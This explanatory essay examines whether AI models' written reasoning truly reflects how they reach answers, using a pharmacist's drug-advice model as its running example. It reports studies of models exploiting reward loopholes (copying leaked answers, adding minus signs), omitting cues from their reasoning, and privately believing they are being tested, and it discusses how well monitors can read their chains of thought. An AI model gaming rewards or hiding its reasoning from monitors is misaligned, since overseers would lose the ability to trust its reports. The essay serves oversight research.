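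These questions were about opinions, but a model checking prescriptions could also pick up from a patient's notes that he gets angry when anyone refuses him a painkiller. If that led the model to soften its warning, the pharmacist would want the reasoning to mention his anger.

### What training does to explanations

Reinforcement learning can make a model's explanations worse. For example, if the reward depends only on the final answer, it does nothing to keep the model's stated reasoning true to how it reached that answer.

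According to Young, Anthropic's 2025 experiments found that training on answers made the reasoning modestly more faithful, but the improvement levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. *RFEval* (2026) compared differently trained versions of the same models and found that reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness, because a correct answer earns the reward even if the reasoning is incoherent. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that models that read images often became less faithful as they were trained for accuracy.

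Having experts reward good explanations does not make a model's explanations true accounts of how it reached its advice. Suppose the model explains the same correct advice in two ways, first by describing how ibuprofen and warfarin cause bleeding, and then by reporting that the word "warfarin" triggered a standard warning. The pharmacist will very likely prefer the first explanation, even if the second is the true account. Training on her choice teaches the model to write the first kind of explanation, whether or not it is true.

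According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, reward models score plausible but unfaithful explanations highly because they have no access to what caused the answer. It cites work by Chua and Evans (2025) in which models trained with rewards for the whole chain of thought preferred unfaithful responses to faithful ones, for every model and cue tested. Models trained only on answers did better at mentioning cues. A pharmacist who rates explanations has the same limitation as a reward model, since she can't see the computation either.

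Rewarding faithfulness directly has proved difficult. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model when its behaviour depended on its reasoning, and found no measurable improvement over a reward for accuracy alone. One likely reason is that the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of reasoning text, whatever it said. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), adding a reward for faithfulness to one for correctness seemed to make both rewards ineffective, and correctness stopped improving. The image-reading models in *On Robustness* earned a reward only when a correct answer followed from consistent reasoning, and they learned to copy helpful captions that the researchers had put in some prompts.

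*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) changes the structure of the training but not the reward, which made shortcuts more visible in the model's reasoning. The result is promising, but it comes from the method's own developers. For now, the pharmacist's team should probably score the advice in the reply and keep its ratings of the chain of thought out of the reward.

### How early the answer is ready

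A model can exploit a fault in the reward while writing reasoning that looks normal. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, look for this without trusting the text. Cheating is usually easier than doing the task, so a model that cheats should be able to earn the reward before it has done much reasoning. Their method, TRACE, cuts the chain of thought at several points, forces the model to answer at each one, and records the average reward. Here are invented figures for two models:

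| Share of the reasoning kept | Model that solves the problem | Model that copies a leaked answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both models earn full reward in the end, but the average over the five points is 0.36 for the first and 0.94 for the second. TRACE scores a response by the area under this curve, which measures much the same thing as the average, and flags the response if its score is above the average score for the model before training.

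The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on maths and programming tasks with planted loopholes. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer to a maths problem, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the reward accepted any negative number, and some models reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer.

When the prompt included leaked answers, TRACE's F1 score for detecting cheating came close to 1.0 in maths, while the score of a larger model that read the full reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. The team could adapt this method to the pharmacist's model by having the judge score replies that the model gives after half its reasoning, or none.

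An early answer doesn't prove that a model cheated, though. A good model may be able to advise against taking ibuprofen with warfarin without written reasoning, just as the pharmacist can. TRACE also doesn't identify the shortcut, although grouping the flagged problems helped the researchers do so. And TRACE can't test a model that learns to skip the reasoning altogether, as one of the researchers' models did, because there is no reasoning to cut short.

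### Whether explanations help specialists catch mistakes

An unfaithful explanation might still be useful if it helped specialists notice wrong answers. Jabbour and colleagues tested a related question with 457 US hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure with help from an AI system that was sometimes deliberately biased. Some also saw a picture highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the system.

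Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations therefore did not reliably protect clinicians from a bad system, even though they showed what the system had used to make its predictions.

Those explanations were images. A written argument might work better because a specialist can check each statement, but it might also work worse because it makes an answer longer and makes it look like more effort went into it. Some of the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* valued those qualities in a chatbot's answer above its accuracy.

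The hospital could test this with its own staff by giving pharmacists 100 replies, 20 of them with planted errors, and showing the explanations to only half of the pharmacists. It should count the good replies they reject as well as the errors they catch, because explanations that make people more suspicious of everything would raise both numbers.

### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

Written reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. Suppose the model has to estimate a patient's kidney function from age, weight and a blood test, then use the estimate to adjust an antibiotic dose. If it can't do all of this in the computation for a single word, it has to write down the estimate, and the later steps use that number. A pharmacist who finds a wrong estimate has probably found the reason for the wrong dose. The model can answer the warfarin question without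 written steps, so any reasoning it writes there is more likely to have played no part in the answer.

Chains of thought may be worth monitoring even though they leave things out. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be very informative about dangerous behaviour without exactly matching the model's computation. Models may also omit harmful hints less often than helpful ones, which would make monitoring more useful. In a study of logic puzzles that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

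Models have also been poor at shaping their reasoning on purpose, which makes it harder for them to hide something from a reader. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported this of leading models.

Both advantages are shrinking. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. These measures are imperfect, but the OpenAI researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems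 without written reasoning.

Explanations also contain some information about how a model will behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The normalized gain, a measure also used in *SkillsBench*, was the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivered. It ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations helped more than those a different model wrote for the same answers, even when the other model was stronger. So a model's explanations seem to draw on information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

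But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the new case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Reading the activity inside the model

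A model's written explanation may leave things out, so another option is to look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a method for translating these numbers into ordinary language. One model turns an activation into a description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accuracy, so the description has to carry a lot of the activation's information.

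The method can reveal things that the model doesn't write, such as when it believes it is being tested. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model's activity indicated this belief but its text never mentioned it. The researchers confirmed such findings with other techniques, which was necessary because the training doesn't reward descriptions for being true. A description can be plausible but wrong, so the pharmacist would face the same problem as with the model's own explanations.

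Even an accurate description may show only that the model contains some information, not that the information affects its answers. The descriptions could reveal a user's likely occupation, but a model can represent that someone is a nurse without using that fact. If the word "bleeding" appeared while the pharmacist's model processed text about warfarin, the team would still have to alter the corresponding activity and see whether the advice changed.

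Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team used to try to explain fully how models work, but now concentrates on tools that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that turn activations into text, but doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Hospitals mostly can't use such tools on commercial models because they have no access to the activations.

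### Tests the pharmacist can run

The pharmacist can test an explanation without seeing inside the model. Suppose that, as before, it cites warfarin and the risk of bleeding.

The pharmacist can start by using the explanation to predict how the model will answer when the case is changed. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase procedure in which the predictor sees the original question, the answer and the changed question, first without the explanation and then with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also used two phases, with both human users and model judges. The pharmacist should predict the model's answer, which may differ from her own.

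If she predicts 35 of 50 answers correctly without the explanations and 41 with them, the normalized gain is (0.82 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.40. That would be slightly higher than the best model's gain in the study by Mayne and colleagues, but 50 cases are too few to be sure the explanations helped. If eight of her predictions changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

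Next, she can test the factor that the explanation cites by removing warfarin from the patient's message, changing nothing else, and running both versions several times. If the model advises against ibuprofen just as often, warfarin did not determine its advice. This inference fails if the patient has another good reason to avoid ibuprofen, such as a stomach ulcer, so she should choose patients who have no such reason. She can also replace warfarin with apixaban, another blood thinner. If the model's explanation was the risk of bleeding, it should still warn against ibuprofen.

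Finally, she can look for factors that matter but don't appear in the explanation. She could add a sentence such as "My neighbour is a nurse and says ibuprofen is fine", first to the message and then to the patient's record. If the model now approves the ibuprofen without mentioning the neighbour in its explanation, she has found an omission. She should also vary the patient's sex, age and spelling, along with ordinary medical facts such as kidney function. When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made little difference.
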